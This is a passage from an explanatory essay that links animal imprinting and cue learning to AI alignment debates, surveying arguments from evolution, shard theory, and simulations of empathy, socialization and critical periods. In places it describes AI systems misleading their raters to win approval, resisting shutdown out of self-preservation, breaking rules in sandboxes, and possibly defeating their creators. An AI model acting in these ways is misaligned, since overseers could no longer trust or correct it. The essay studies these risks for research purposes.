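| Japanese quail call in answer to the chick | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Same calls, not in answer to the chick | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Answering bobwhite chicks for five minutes erased their preference for their own species. In earlier studies, chicks needed four to eight hours of passive listening just to learn one particular hen's call. Answering them for longer didn't strengthen the effect, but answering them irregularly did, and those chicks went on to prefer the Japanese quail.

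In nature, the bird that answers a chick is usually its mother, so responsiveness is itself a good cue. A learner's influence over a cue is dangerous only if the learner gains by producing the cue without the target, and a chick would gain nothing by getting an answer from something other than its mother.

An animal can use a second cue as a backup when the first is missing, or it can require both cues as an extra check. These two uses have opposite effects. Suppose one child in ten is a sibling, and each of two independent cues marks 80% of siblings and 5% of other children.

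| Rule for treating a child as a sibling | Siblings recognized | Others mistaken for siblings | Chance that a marked child is a sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Either cue | 96% | 9.75% | 52% |
| Both cues | 64% | 0.25% | 97% |

A backup cue identifies more siblings but makes the overall rule less valid, while an extra check has the opposite effects. In the human model, co-residence is a backup for the maternal cue. A warbler that inspects its eggs adds a check to the nest rule. Real cues are usually correlated, which shrinks both effects. Among older siblings, Lieberman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between the maternal cue and years of co-residence.

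Lopsided costs don't make a cue any more accurate. They only lower the standard it has to meet.

### What makes a preference last

Persistence preserves mistakes as well as correct learning, so its value is proportional to the cue's validity at the time of learning. An animal with a poor early cue would do better to stay flexible.

Learned responses can persist without a sensitive period, as lasting taste aversions in adult rats show. Whether human siblings have a sensitive period is unsettled. The Taiwanese birth records and Luo's small study suggest that they do, but the survey by Lieberman and colleagues suggests that they don't.

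Even the ducklings' critical period is somewhat flexible. Gottlieb found that, for ducklings that had not heard their own voices in the egg, recordings worked equally well before and after hatching, as long as he waited two days to test the birds.

A preference that forms early can still be easily lost. Bobwhite chicks kept in groups of 10 to 15 and free to call, which is close to normal for their species, lost their preference after five minutes of hearing the wrong calls in reply to their own.

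### Testing the conditions by manipulation

An experimenter can separate the effects of these conditions by changing one and holding the rest fixed. The quail experiment is a good model because both groups heard the same sounds at the same times, and only the chick's control over them differed. Comparing species can't separate these effects, because a rat differs from a chick in far more than how it learns.

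To test the causal tie between a cue and what it indicates, researchers could leave that tie intact and vary how often something else produces the cue. On developed beaches, they could screen randomly chosen turtle nests from artificial light and then follow the hatchlings' tracks. To test backup cues, they could let chicks learn to recognize a hen by sight, by sound, by both or by neither, and then test them with one cue missing.

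A cue may hold whenever adult life resembles early life, or it may also require early life to resemble the ancestral environment. Separating these possibilities requires a crossed design. Researchers would raise some animals in natural surroundings and others in altered ones, then move half of each group to the other surroundings as adults. Animals that stay in altered surroundings should do as well as those that stay in natural ones if only the match between early and later life matters, but worse if early life must also resemble the ancestral environment.

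Each experiment should measure the first choice, the choice after a challenge, and the choice in a new place. If the sorting in the table is right, decoys should affect only how many animals learn the wrong thing, and extra exposure should affect only how firmly each animal holds to what it learned. McCabe describes the one clear result of this kind, in which longer training left chicks' first choice unchanged but made it harder to disrupt.

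Experimental manipulation can also mislead, as Gottlieb discovered by accident. His ducklings needed 48 hours to show a preference after hearing the embryonic call at a steady four notes per second. When he varied the speed, as real embryos do, the delay disappeared, so it came from the steady recording rather than from how ducklings form memories.

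## Do these cases make AI alignment look easier?

*AI alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Imprinting and taste aversion might make it look easier, since a crude cue can give an animal a lasting and usually helpful preference. But in the best-known argument from evolution to AI, the human mind is evidence that alignment is harder.

### People do not pursue fitness

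Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in the institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training a system hard on an exact objective doesn't make the system pursue that objective in new surroundings. His example is natural selection, which optimized human ancestors only for inclusive fitness. The people it produced want many things, but hardly anyone wants fitness for its own sake, and many use contraception.

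Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the other standard example, sweet food, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they are arguing against the intuition that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with friendly AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases them as saying that someone who knew only how selection works would have struggled to predict that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Sucralose is the clearest case because it tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, so people still respond to the cue when the target, energy, is missing.

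Yudkowsky also explains why a change might leave a system's abilities intact but not its goals. A creature with false beliefs makes bad predictions and suffers for them, so almost any training pushes it toward true beliefs. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the objective in training but departs from it elsewhere. People could therefore become able to land on the Moon while their behavior drifted away from fitness. The drift also came late, in a burst of new technology, and Yudkowsky expects an AI system to look fine until it suddenly becomes much more capable. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs that don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends would tend to kill everyone as a side effect.

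The premise about people is sound, although *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues against it on the grounds that many people want children and not just sex, and that some go through fertility treatment to have them. A commenter replied with the example of sperm donation. A man can father hundreds of children through a British clinic or over Facebook, at little cost, but nearly all men settle for one or two. The commenter estimates that they pass up a fitness gain of more than 10,000%. By comparison, the gene that lets adults digest milk, one of the most strongly favored in human history, gave an advantage of about 5%.

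That estimate can't apply to men in general. Every child has one father and one mother, so if men and women are equally numerous, men can't have more children on average than women. An individual man could still take the opportunity, but almost none do, which is hard to explain if men are trying to maximize their fitness.

The inference from people to AI is much weaker than the premise. One case can show that an objective sometimes fails to become a goal, but not how often that happens or whether another training process would fail in the same way.

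### Selection had no one to select

Selection may have failed to make humans value inclusive fitness for a reason that doesn't apply to AI: our ancestors had no concept of it. Yudkowsky himself points out in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that human brains have been able to represent natural selection for less than two centuries. Nobody could value fitness before anyone could think about it, so there was no variation in that trait for selection to act on. A language model's pretraining text, however, describes what people value at great length, so the model already has that concept when developers begin fine-tuning.

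Understanding a goal doesn't make anyone pursue it. Biology students who learn about inclusive fitness don't start trying to maximize their own. The order may matter, since students learn the concept after their values have largely formed, whereas a model learns about human values before its own have formed. That is a reason for some hope, but a model could still understand exactly what its developers want and pursue something else.

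Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the difficulty goes beyond fitness. Each brain learns its own concepts, and the genome has no list of which neurons will represent death or power. Turner infers that genes can't directly specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about seeking power, and have to work through cruder signals, such as sugar on the tongue. Developers are in a similar position, because choosing the training algorithm and the data doesn't let them tell when a model is thinking about trees.

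People come to care about fairly predictable things, including their families, food and dogs. Turner finds this encouraging because, if crude signals can produce lasting attachments to real things, developers may not need a perfect reward either.

Imprinting is a good example of Turner's idea and also shows its limits. A chick normally becomes attached to one particular hen, but a chick kept with a red box becomes attached to the box. The crude signal gives a predictable result only where the environment supplies the right thing to learn about.

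Turner's word "inaccessible" may also be too strong. In principle, a genome could encode a few rough examples of a tree and attach a drive to whichever neurons in the mature brain responded to them most. Nobody has shown that genes do this, but the possibility means Turner's conclusion about brains is still a hypothesis.

*The heritability of human values* raises an objection from behavior genetics, the study of how inherited differences contribute to differences between people. If values are partly heritable, genes must influence them somehow. That is true, but genes could do so through crude signals. For example, someone who inherits a tendency to enjoy company more may grow up to value friendship more. Heritability would count against Turner only if people inherited values more specific than such signals could explain.

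### Which kind of learning is training like?

Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed an account of human values called *shard theory*, think that a person's learning over a lifetime is better evidence about AI than the evolution of the species. Selection changes genes, which build a brain with a reward system, and that brain learns what to value. Training instead adjusts a model's weights directly, much as experience adjusts the connections in a brain. Anyone can also study the values of billions of people today, while the human species evolved only once, under conditions nobody can observe.

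Human lives look fairly reassuring on this view. A person who grew up loving dogs would probably not get rid of them if she became enormously powerful. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member. Their values came from rewarding experiences, but they don't treat reward as the goal.

This comparison has two weak points. People all have nearly the same reward system, so billions of human lives are closer to one design tried in many environments than to billions of designs. Selection also had a very long time to shape that system, while a developer has to build a reward from scratch. Human lives suggest that some reward systems reliably produce decent values, but they provide much less evidence about how to find one.

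The button example is also less reassuring for a developer than for the person who refuses to press the button. She keeps her family and is glad of it. But from the reward designer's point of view, she has learned to want something else, and whether that is good depends on what the designer wanted.

A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* tried to estimate how far human learning is from producing someone who could safely hold great power. If one person in $n$ is kind enough, choosing that person takes

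$$\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates. One in a thousand comes to about 10 bits. Even one in a billion, the gloomiest answer another commenter gave, comes to about 30, which doesn't sound like much.

But whoever does the choosing needs a test, and any test would have to measure a proxy for what matters, which is how a person who isn't being watched treats those who can't retaliate. The 30 bits of selection would then pick people who do well on the test. So the calculation gives the amount of selection required but doesn't provide a valid cue to select on, which is the hard part.

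Pope goes further in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* and sees no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* argues that for most of human history, nearly everything people learned died with them. Once culture let each generation build on the last, human abilities grew rapidly without much genetic change. AI training doesn't discard what the model has learned after every short lifetime, so there is no comparable gain to be had from starting to preserve it.

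That is a good reason to doubt that AI must repeat the sudden human jump. It is a weaker objection to the argument about goals, because an objective can also fail to become a goal when progress is slow.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, also prefers the comparison with learning in a human lifetime, but he has found a use for the comparison with evolution. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his thought experiment about an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then goes away for 100,000 years. The analogy fits better the longer developers leave a system to learn without correcting it. A company that checks its models every week is very unlike Ev, but it becomes more like Ev if it lets AI systems train their successors and checks only the final product.

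Developers can also do things that selection could not. They can test a model in thousands of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and partly inspect what happens inside it. Defenders of the book reply that the analogy was meant only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. Their pessimism rests on further claims that some flaws appear only after long reflection or only in AIs built by other AIs, and that nobody can safely test what a model would do with a real chance to take over. This defense is fair, but it means that the evolution analogy supports only a small part of their argument and that the further claims need separate evidence.

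Hanson objects that the argument proves too much. If how a mind formed reveals so little about what it will want elsewhere, then people should also expect their distant descendants to have alien values, since those descendants will grow up in very different cultures. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard such changes as minor because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. They could reasonably answer that these descendants, unlike an AI, will at least inherit roughly the same reward system. But they would then be conceding that much depends on the learner's design, which is close to what Turner and Pope believe.

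### Have human drives held up better than the argument implies?

A more radical reply is that selection was never aiming at fitness. Selection favored dark peppered moths in England's sooty industrial cities, then light ones again once the air was cleaner. On this view, *fitness* is just a measure of how strongly selection favors a trait at the time. If a breeder who wants light moths keeps only those, the genes for lightness have the highest fitness by definition, even though the breeder wasn't aiming at fitness.

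Selection favored a mixture of drives in people, including drives to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and people still have all of these. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them. Contraception may also have changed family life less than the argument suggests, since foragers have long limited their families by infanticide. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide.

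The reply is right that people haven't turned into something their ancestors wouldn't recognize, so human history doesn't support the expectation that an AI's goals will become unrecognizable after training. But each of the moths' colors spread when it helped them survive and reproduce, so reproduction is a better candidate for the target than either color. An AI learning to play Go may likewise favor one tactic early in training and another later, while the objective of winning stays the same.

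The evidence about foragers also doesn't show that nothing has gone wrong. A mother who has to carry her children from camp to camp may raise more of them to adulthood if she has fewer births. In a rich country where women average about 1.5 children, the same willingness to limit families has a different effect. With roughly two children needed to replace two parents, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the last, and after ten generations

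$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$$

only about 6% of the original number would be left, if nothing changed. The drives have persisted but no longer serve fitness nearly as well, which is all that the modest version of Yudkowsky's argument needs.

Fetishes suggest that a drive can also go wrong as it develops. Contraception and sucralose are new, so they can separate a drive from its target even if the drive developed normally. Feet are not new, yet some men are attracted mainly to them. One explanation is that genes encode only rough cues to what is sexy, such as smooth skin and certain movements, and each brain learns the category from those cues and its own early experience. Most people learn something close to the category that leads to children, but a few learn a different one.

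Nobody has good evidence for how any particular fetish forms, and some, such as those for latex, involve materials our ancestors never encountered. But the general point is plausible without those details. A rule that goes wrong in a few percent of people can survive selection, because the rest have children. A developer may not be able to accept such a rule, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If the model learns the wrong category in training, all the copies share the mistake.

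### The case of social status

The most interesting counterexample is the drive for social status, which Eli Tyre argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* survived the move to modern life remarkably well. Signs of status vary widely, from money to military success to scientific citations. People still recognize them, and some plan for decades to acquire them in careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved.

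Tyre later called the post badly written and restated its point more narrowly. He had sometimes heard people claim or imply that selection could only give people desires for things close to the senses, such as sweetness, and never for an abstract concept. Male sexual preferences fit that claim quite well, because a man who finds a woman attractive doesn't usually stop when he learns that she is infertile. But people also seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face, so no list of sights and sounds seems to capture their desire for status. Tyre concludes only that this explanation of why evolution failed is wrong or incomplete, not that alignment is easy.

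Byrnes replied with a possible mechanism: he thinks the brain produces a reward when someone, especially a friend or an idol, seems to feel good while thinking about or dealing with us. This begins with faces and voices, then spreads to similar situations such as online conversations. If he is right, a fairly crude signal has grown into a broad and lasting drive, much as Turner would expect. But Byrnes adds that this mechanism works for certain social goals and wouldn't work for an arbitrary concept like inclusive fitness.

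Another commenter pointed out that Tyre had treated several separate claims as one. People clearly make long-term plans for status, and they use their understanding of their society to do it. It doesn't follow that they have a single goal, or that the goal matches anything someone could have defined beforehand. Most people may just have a collection of loosely related wishes to be admired, included and obeyed.

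Tyre raised the most serious problem himself in a footnote. The drive for status may seem to have hit its target only because we use "status" to mean whatever people turned out to seek. One commenter noted that learning how some primates mark status by grooming had not made him want to be groomed. Humans pursue human status, and the concept and the drive probably developed together.

### A lasting preference can be the wrong one

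Most of the optimistic replies have the same problem. Their examples of success are values that people already have and that have lasted, but a developer has to name the value before training starts.

| What people ended up with | Has it lasted into modern life? | Does it still serve fitness there? |
|---|---|---|
| A taste for sweetness | Yes | Often not, and hardly at all with sucralose |
| A desire for sex | Yes | Much less where people use contraception |
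| A desire for children | Mostly | Yes, but too weakly to keep rich populations from shrinking |
| A drive for status | Yes | Unclear |
| Lack of interest in childhood companions | Yes, in the Taiwanese marriages | Not when the companions were unrelated |

The last column, not the middle one, corresponds to a developer's problem. A reader who looks only at the middle column will think that selection did very well.

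A preference that generalizes well can even make misalignment worse. Suppose developers want a model to be honest, but training gives it a preference for approval from the people who rate its answers. If that preference is fragile, it may stop guiding the model's behavior in new situations, and someone may notice. But if it is as adaptable as the human drive for status, the model will find ways to win approval in those situations too, including from people it has misled.

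These cases make one part of alignment look easier, because they are good evidence that a learner can get a stable, flexible preference from a crude signal. Some versions of the argument from evolution seem to rule this out. But the cases give little reason to think that whoever supplies the signal can choose which preference the learner gets.

### What would change each side's mind?

Yudkowsky should become more optimistic if developers named a value in advance, trained a model to have it, and found that the model still acted on it after becoming far more capable. But *AGI Ruin* also argues that some failures may appear only once an AI really could defeat its creators, so MIRI might give little weight to earlier success. That may be correct, but it also means that hardly any safe observation could count against the view unless its supporters specify which failures they expect to see before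 then.

Turner and Pope should become more pessimistic if models with similar training developed values that nobody could predict from what they had been rewarded for, or if a model's values shifted whenever it became more capable. Experiments on goal misgeneralization test part of this. Pope already relies more on evidence from machine learning than he used to. He once gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about how values form and evolution about 4%, but later shifted much of the weight to machine learning results.

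Testing the status case requires defining the drive's target before looking at what people ended up pursuing. Status could mean a person's actual standing among others, and approval could mean the feeling that someone thinks well of them. The two have nearly always gone together, but Byrnes suggests that flattering digital companions may separate them. If people with such companions lose interest in what their neighbors and colleagues think of them, then the drive was always for approval, which used to indicate status.

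## Have machines been built that learn in this way?

Researchers have built simple artificial agents that become attached to an object they grow up with, though far less reliably than chicks do. Other simulated agents learn to feed a partner or follow rules of conduct, but mostly because their designers supplied the care or the right rewards for them to learn from.

### Raising agents in a chick's chamber

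In 2013 Justin Wood raised newborn chicks alone in chambers where the only object was an animation on a screen. Pak, Lee and colleagues copied those chambers in a video game engine, raised simulated agents in them, and compared the agents with the real chicks (*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, 2023).

Each chick spent its first week with one object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, the researchers recorded which of two screens the chick stayed near. To test whether it had imprinted, they showed the familiar object on one screen and left the other blank. In a harder test, they showed the familiar object from one of 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, and an unfamiliar object of the same size and color on the other screen. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angles the chick had grown up with,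 so on most trials it was the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen in its first week.

The agents could move forward and back, turn, and see through a camera. Nobody rewarded them for approaching the object. Their reward came from a built-in measure of novelty, of which the researchers tried three. In one, part of the network predicted what the agent would see after its next action, and the reward was roughly the size of the error:

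$$r = \lVert \text{what the agent saw} - \text{what it predicted} \rVert^2$$

The agents learned from this reward by standard reinforcement learning. After a million time steps the researchers froze the network's weights, to imitate the end of the chick's sensitive period, and gave the agents the same tests.

| | 23 chicks | 312 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinted on the object | 100% | 37% |
| Average time near the object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
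| Recognized the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, apparently because its image looked more like what they had seen before. All these figures describe small agents from 2023, so they don't show how wide the gap is today.

Poor vision may not be the main cause of the agents' trouble. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, trained vision networks on 10,000 images from a virtual chamber containing one object. The best networks could tell that object from a second one at new angles about as well as chicks could. However, the networks had a final layer trained on labeled pictures of both objects, while the chicks had no labels and had seen only one object. Pak and colleagues suspect that the agents' trouble lies in memory, decision making and action. But the 2021 networks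 had 18 layers and the agents' visual system had two, so vision could still be part of the problem.

The reward may also be part of the problem. The agents were rewarded for novelty throughout, whereas an imprinted chick seeks out what it knows, except during a short early phase when it prefers slight novelty. The agents probably approached the object because a moving thing in an empty white room is hard to predict. Rewarding familiarity instead wouldn't fix this, because the most familiar sight in the chamber is a blank wall. A chick needs some reason to approach a conspicuous object before it becomes familiar, and chicks have evolved a tendency to do so.

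The same surroundings can therefore produce very different preferences in different learners. Even agents with the same learning rule, raised in the same chamber, ended up behaving quite differently from one another, while most of the chicks behaved alike. Copying an animal's developmental environment isn't enough to reproduce its behavior, because part of what makes that behavior predictable is in the animal. The experiment can't identify that part, since a chick differs from these agents in almost every way. It also doesn't test whether preferences last, because freezing the agents' weights made every preference permanent.

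### Using a crude detector to find a learned concept

A developer might want an AI system to care about something that no simple program can recognize, such as another person's welfare. The system will probably form its own concept of welfare as it learns about the world, but the developer doesn't know where in the network to find it. Jacob Cannell proposes a solution as part of *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, an online essay about making AI safe by copying how the brain produces empathy and love. The idea has four steps:

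1. The developer builds a crude detector for the target. It only has to be right fairly often in the system's early surroundings.
2. The system learns about its world and forms its own concepts, some of them much more accurate than the detector.
3. A matching process looks for the learned concept that is active at the same times as the detector.
4. The system's drive attaches to that concept, which replaces the detector.

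Cannell regards imprinting as one example. On this account, an old part of the chick's brain has a simple "mother" circuit just good enough to locate the "mother" concept that a newer part has learned.

This resembles the chick's two processes, a coarse bias toward things with a head and neck and a separate memory for what the chick finds there. But the chick's bias works mainly by moving the chick close to a hen, which it then learns about. Cannell's detector doesn't need to affect what the system learns, only which concept the drive attaches to. Another difference is that the chick's bias persists after learning, since chicks that have imprinted on a box can still shift toward a stuffed fowl.

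The matching can pick the wrong concept because it favors the concept that best fits the detector, which may not be the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chick's mother is in view for 300 of 1,000 moments and other animals are in view for another 50. The detector fires in 80% of the moments when the mother or another animal is in view, and never otherwise.

| Learned concept | Both active | Both inactive | Moments in agreement |
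|---|---|---|---|
| "My mother" | 240 | 660 | 900 |
| "Any animal" | 280 | 650 | 930 |

The matching would select "any animal", and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. If no other animal ever came by, the two concepts would tie at 940. A chick has less trouble because it stores the features of the particular hen in front of it, rather than searching for the concept that best explains when its bias is active.

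The matching also has to happen at the right time. If it happens too early, the right concept may not exist yet, and the drive will attach to a cruder one. If it happens too late, a capable system may have learned to set off the detector itself. Once the detector is gone, nothing is left to correct a bad match.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the matching step in this proposal. Cannell plans to test and improve designs for empathy and altruism in simulated worlds closed off from the real one.

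### Agents that share a partner's hunger

Cannell thinks empathy works in a similar way, and that crude detectors for facial expressions, gaze and tone of voice help the brain find its learned models of what others feel. But someone can know how another person feels and still not care. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) separated knowing from caring in a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

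The simulated agents try to keep their energy near a set level, as an animal does with its body temperature. Biologists call this *homeostasis*. In the simplest version, only one of the two agents has food. At each step this agent, the helper, either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance at each step of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

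Each agent has a *drive* $D$, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. The helper's reward is proportional to how much its drive has fallen:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Some helpers could see the partner's energy. For others, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the helper's own:

$$D = D_{\text{helper}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Only helpers with this coupling kept both agents alive. Helpers that could see the partner's hunger but weren't coupled to it rarely shared food. Coupled helpers that couldn't see the partner's hunger passed food almost indiscriminately, while those that could see it passed food when the partner needed it. The pattern also held in two larger worlds where the agents had to fetch and carry the food. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) had already reported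 the same main result.

The result follows almost directly from the reward. With coupling, feeding a hungry partner lowers the helper's drive by about 1.5, half as much as feeding itself when hungry. Without coupling it earns nothing, and the helper risks going hungry. The partner's death does end the run for both of them, which might look like a selfish reason to help. But the rewards are changes in drive, so over a whole run (ignoring discounting, which makes later rewards count for less) they add up to

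$$\beta\,(D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}})$$

however long the run lasts. The helper gains nothing by living longer, so it has no selfish reason to keep its partner alive. The designers wrote the care into the reward, and the agents learned how to act on it.

In a further simulation, the helper couldn't observe its partner's energy. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, a simple stand-in for a facial expression. The helper knew its own energy and its own display, so it could learn to infer energy from the display and then apply the same rule to its partner. This avoids the labeling problem that makes kinship so hard to learn, because the helper can use its own energy and display as labeled examples even though it never gets to check its guesses about the partner.

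| What the helper had | Average steps survived, with a trained reader | With an untrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the display only | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

The benefit of training the reader is clear only for helpers with both sight and coupling. For coupling alone, the confidence intervals overlap a good deal. The display was also an unusually good proxy cue, because both agents produced it by exactly the same rule and the partner could not fake it. An AI system reading people's faces could not count on either condition. If it were rewarded whenever people looked happy, it might learn to make them look happy without improving their lives.

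### Would vulnerable machines come to care?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that care could arise in a machine without anyone programming it in. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. They start with a machine that the world can damage or permanently disable, and that acts to keep itself going. Such a machine benefits from keeping its options open, which they describe as maximizing *empowerment*, its influence over what happens later. Other agents can greatly expand or shrink those options, so over a long enough time the machine benefits from keeping them capable too. It may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, since the line between self and world partly depends on what it can predict and control.

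The evidence they cite doesn't show that being vulnerable is enough to make a machine care. In a coupling experiment like Yoshida and Man's, sharing appeared only after the partner's needs became part of the helper's drive. In another simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move around more, but the agent was maximizing the variety of its possible futures, and the designers had included the pet's states in those futures.

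Another problem is that care that starts as a strategy may end when the other party stops being useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that the wider sense of self would take over, but they cite no evidence of this happening. They also concede that a machine built to preserve itself might resist being shut down. They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares some of our priorities. This reply seems optimistic given the coupling results, where an agent's own survival never made it help anyone.

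### Bringing machines up among people

Another proposal is to have machines learn among people from the start. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) review how animals learn about the world by acting in it. They argue that people's care for others and adherence to ethical rules rest on bodily feeling, empathy and attachment, and that much of what we know and value comes from living with other people. Robots that learned through continuous interaction with humans might therefore develop values and an understanding of the world closer to ours.

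They acknowledge that neuroscience doesn't yet offer a method precise enough for engineers to follow, and that nobody knows which features of animal learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. Machines trained passively may even arrive at similar representations in some areas. The chick chambers also suggest that a social upbringing would help only a learner equipped to take the right things from it. A child and a dog, for example, can grow up in the same family and learn very different things from it.

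*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a much simpler version of this idea mathematically and then simulates it with small neural networks. The model has many copies of one agent. In each round, all copies face the same situation and choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy. Each copy that made the rewarded choice produces $m$ new copies, and the rest disappear.

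If the environment rewards the task in a fraction $p$ of rounds, and a fraction $f$ of the copies choose it, the population's long-run growth rate is

$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f = p$. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, a population that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, just as every member of a lineage with a fixed response suffers when that response is wrong. If 80% of the copies choose the task instead, the population avoids this. This result depends on all copies sharing the same risk. If each copy's reward were independent, always choosing the task would be best.

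A learner can approach the right fraction by counting. If a situation has come up $n$ times and the task was the rewarded choice in $k$ of them, the learner chooses the task with probability

$$f = \frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards. They then ask what happens if a socialized agent moves to a test environment, or *sandbox*, that rewards only finishing the task. The table covers the case where people never reward breaking the rule.

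| Lessons from people | Sandbox lessons before the agent breaks the rule half the time | Sandbox lessons before a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times as much socialization makes the habit a hundred times as hard to reverse but delays the first violation less than tenfold. If many copies run at once, the first violation by any of them comes even sooner. A learner that forgets does much worse. If each new lesson moves its behavior a tenth of the way toward the latest reward, seven sandbox lessons are enough to reverse any amount of socialization.

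The small networks depended on memory in the same way. One network had about 139 lessons per situation from simulated human rewards, then replayed its whole history while it trained in the sandbox. After 21 sandbox lessons per situation, it broke the rule only 12% of the time. Similar networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four.

To test transfer, the researchers also raised the task's value to twice the highest level in training. Of three networks that had learned to predict which choice people would reward, two broke the rule 8% or 9% of the time. The third, which also received a signal marking the situations where people never reward breaking the rule, broke it 43% of the time. Networks that had learned by trial and error to repeat their own rewarded choices had followed the rule perfectly in the trained range, but now broke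 it 69% to 83% of the time.

All of this assumes that the reward is valid. In the model, the agent always sees correctly which choice people rewarded, can't manipulate the people judging it, and can't stop to ask what they want. Brennan and colleagues point out that a badly designed environment would socialize an agent toward bad behavior just as effectively. They propose an experiment on a language model but haven't run it.

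Their counting learner also has no sensitive period. Its behavior depends only on how many lessons of each kind it has had, so a hundred lessons from people and fifty in the sandbox have the same effect in either order. Early lessons protect it only because there are many of them and it retains them all. Longer training also protects a chick's preference, but so does the chick's habit of avoiding unfamiliar things, which the counting learner lacks.

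## Does early training fix lasting dispositions in neural networks?

Early training could shape a neural network in ways that later training can't easily undo. Early examples might therefore affect the network more than late ones, whereas a learner that only counts examples gives them all equal weight. If early training does have this lasting effect, developers could give a model good dispositions early and expect them to survive later pressure.

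### Early damage to vision

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) looked for a critical period in networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. At the start of training, the researchers shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and then enlarged it, which blurred it much as a cataract would. They then trained the network on clear images for another 160 *epochs* (passes through the training data), as many as they gave a control network that never saw blurred images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network remained much less accurate than the control, with up to three times as many errors.

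The harm from blur depended on its timing as well as its duration. Blur lasting 40 epochs did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none once its performance had leveled off.

Other early disturbances, upside-down images and shuffled labels, did no lasting harm, and networks recovered quickly once the researchers corrected them. Images of pure noise did less damage than blurred ones, apparently because the network learned nothing from noise but learned from blur that images have no fine detail. The wrong sound likewise did more harm to the muted ducklings than silence did.

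To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues measured *Fisher information*, which is high for a weight if a small change in it greatly changes the network's output. The total over all weights is

$$\text{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives label $y$ to image $x$. This total rose steeply early in training and then fell, closely following the network's sensitivity to blur. After the fall, the network kept improving slightly but could no longer shift work between its layers. If it had learned from blurred images for too long, its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the images became clear. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that temporary blur did more permanent damage in deeper networks.

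These experiments show that bad early training can permanently limit what a network learns to detect, which is an ability rather than a preference. Training on shuffled labels is arguably closer to instilling a bad disposition, because it changes how the network responds to what it detects, and the networks recovered from that training.

### Language models forget their first language

People usually find a new language harder to learn after childhood, but adults who move abroad rarely forget their first one. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether either pattern appears in two small language models, GPT-2 (137 million weights) and RoBERTa (125 million). They trained the models on English paired with German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words)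 of each language.

Neither pattern appeared. Models that learned English second did at least as well in it as models that learned both languages from the start. Models that learned English first forgot almost all of it once they trained only on the other language. Training for 48 epochs per language instead of six didn't prevent the forgetting.

The researchers then produced both patterns by making the models less *plastic*, or less easy to change. After the first language, they added a penalty called *elastic weight consolidation* to the training objective. In its usual form, the model minimizes

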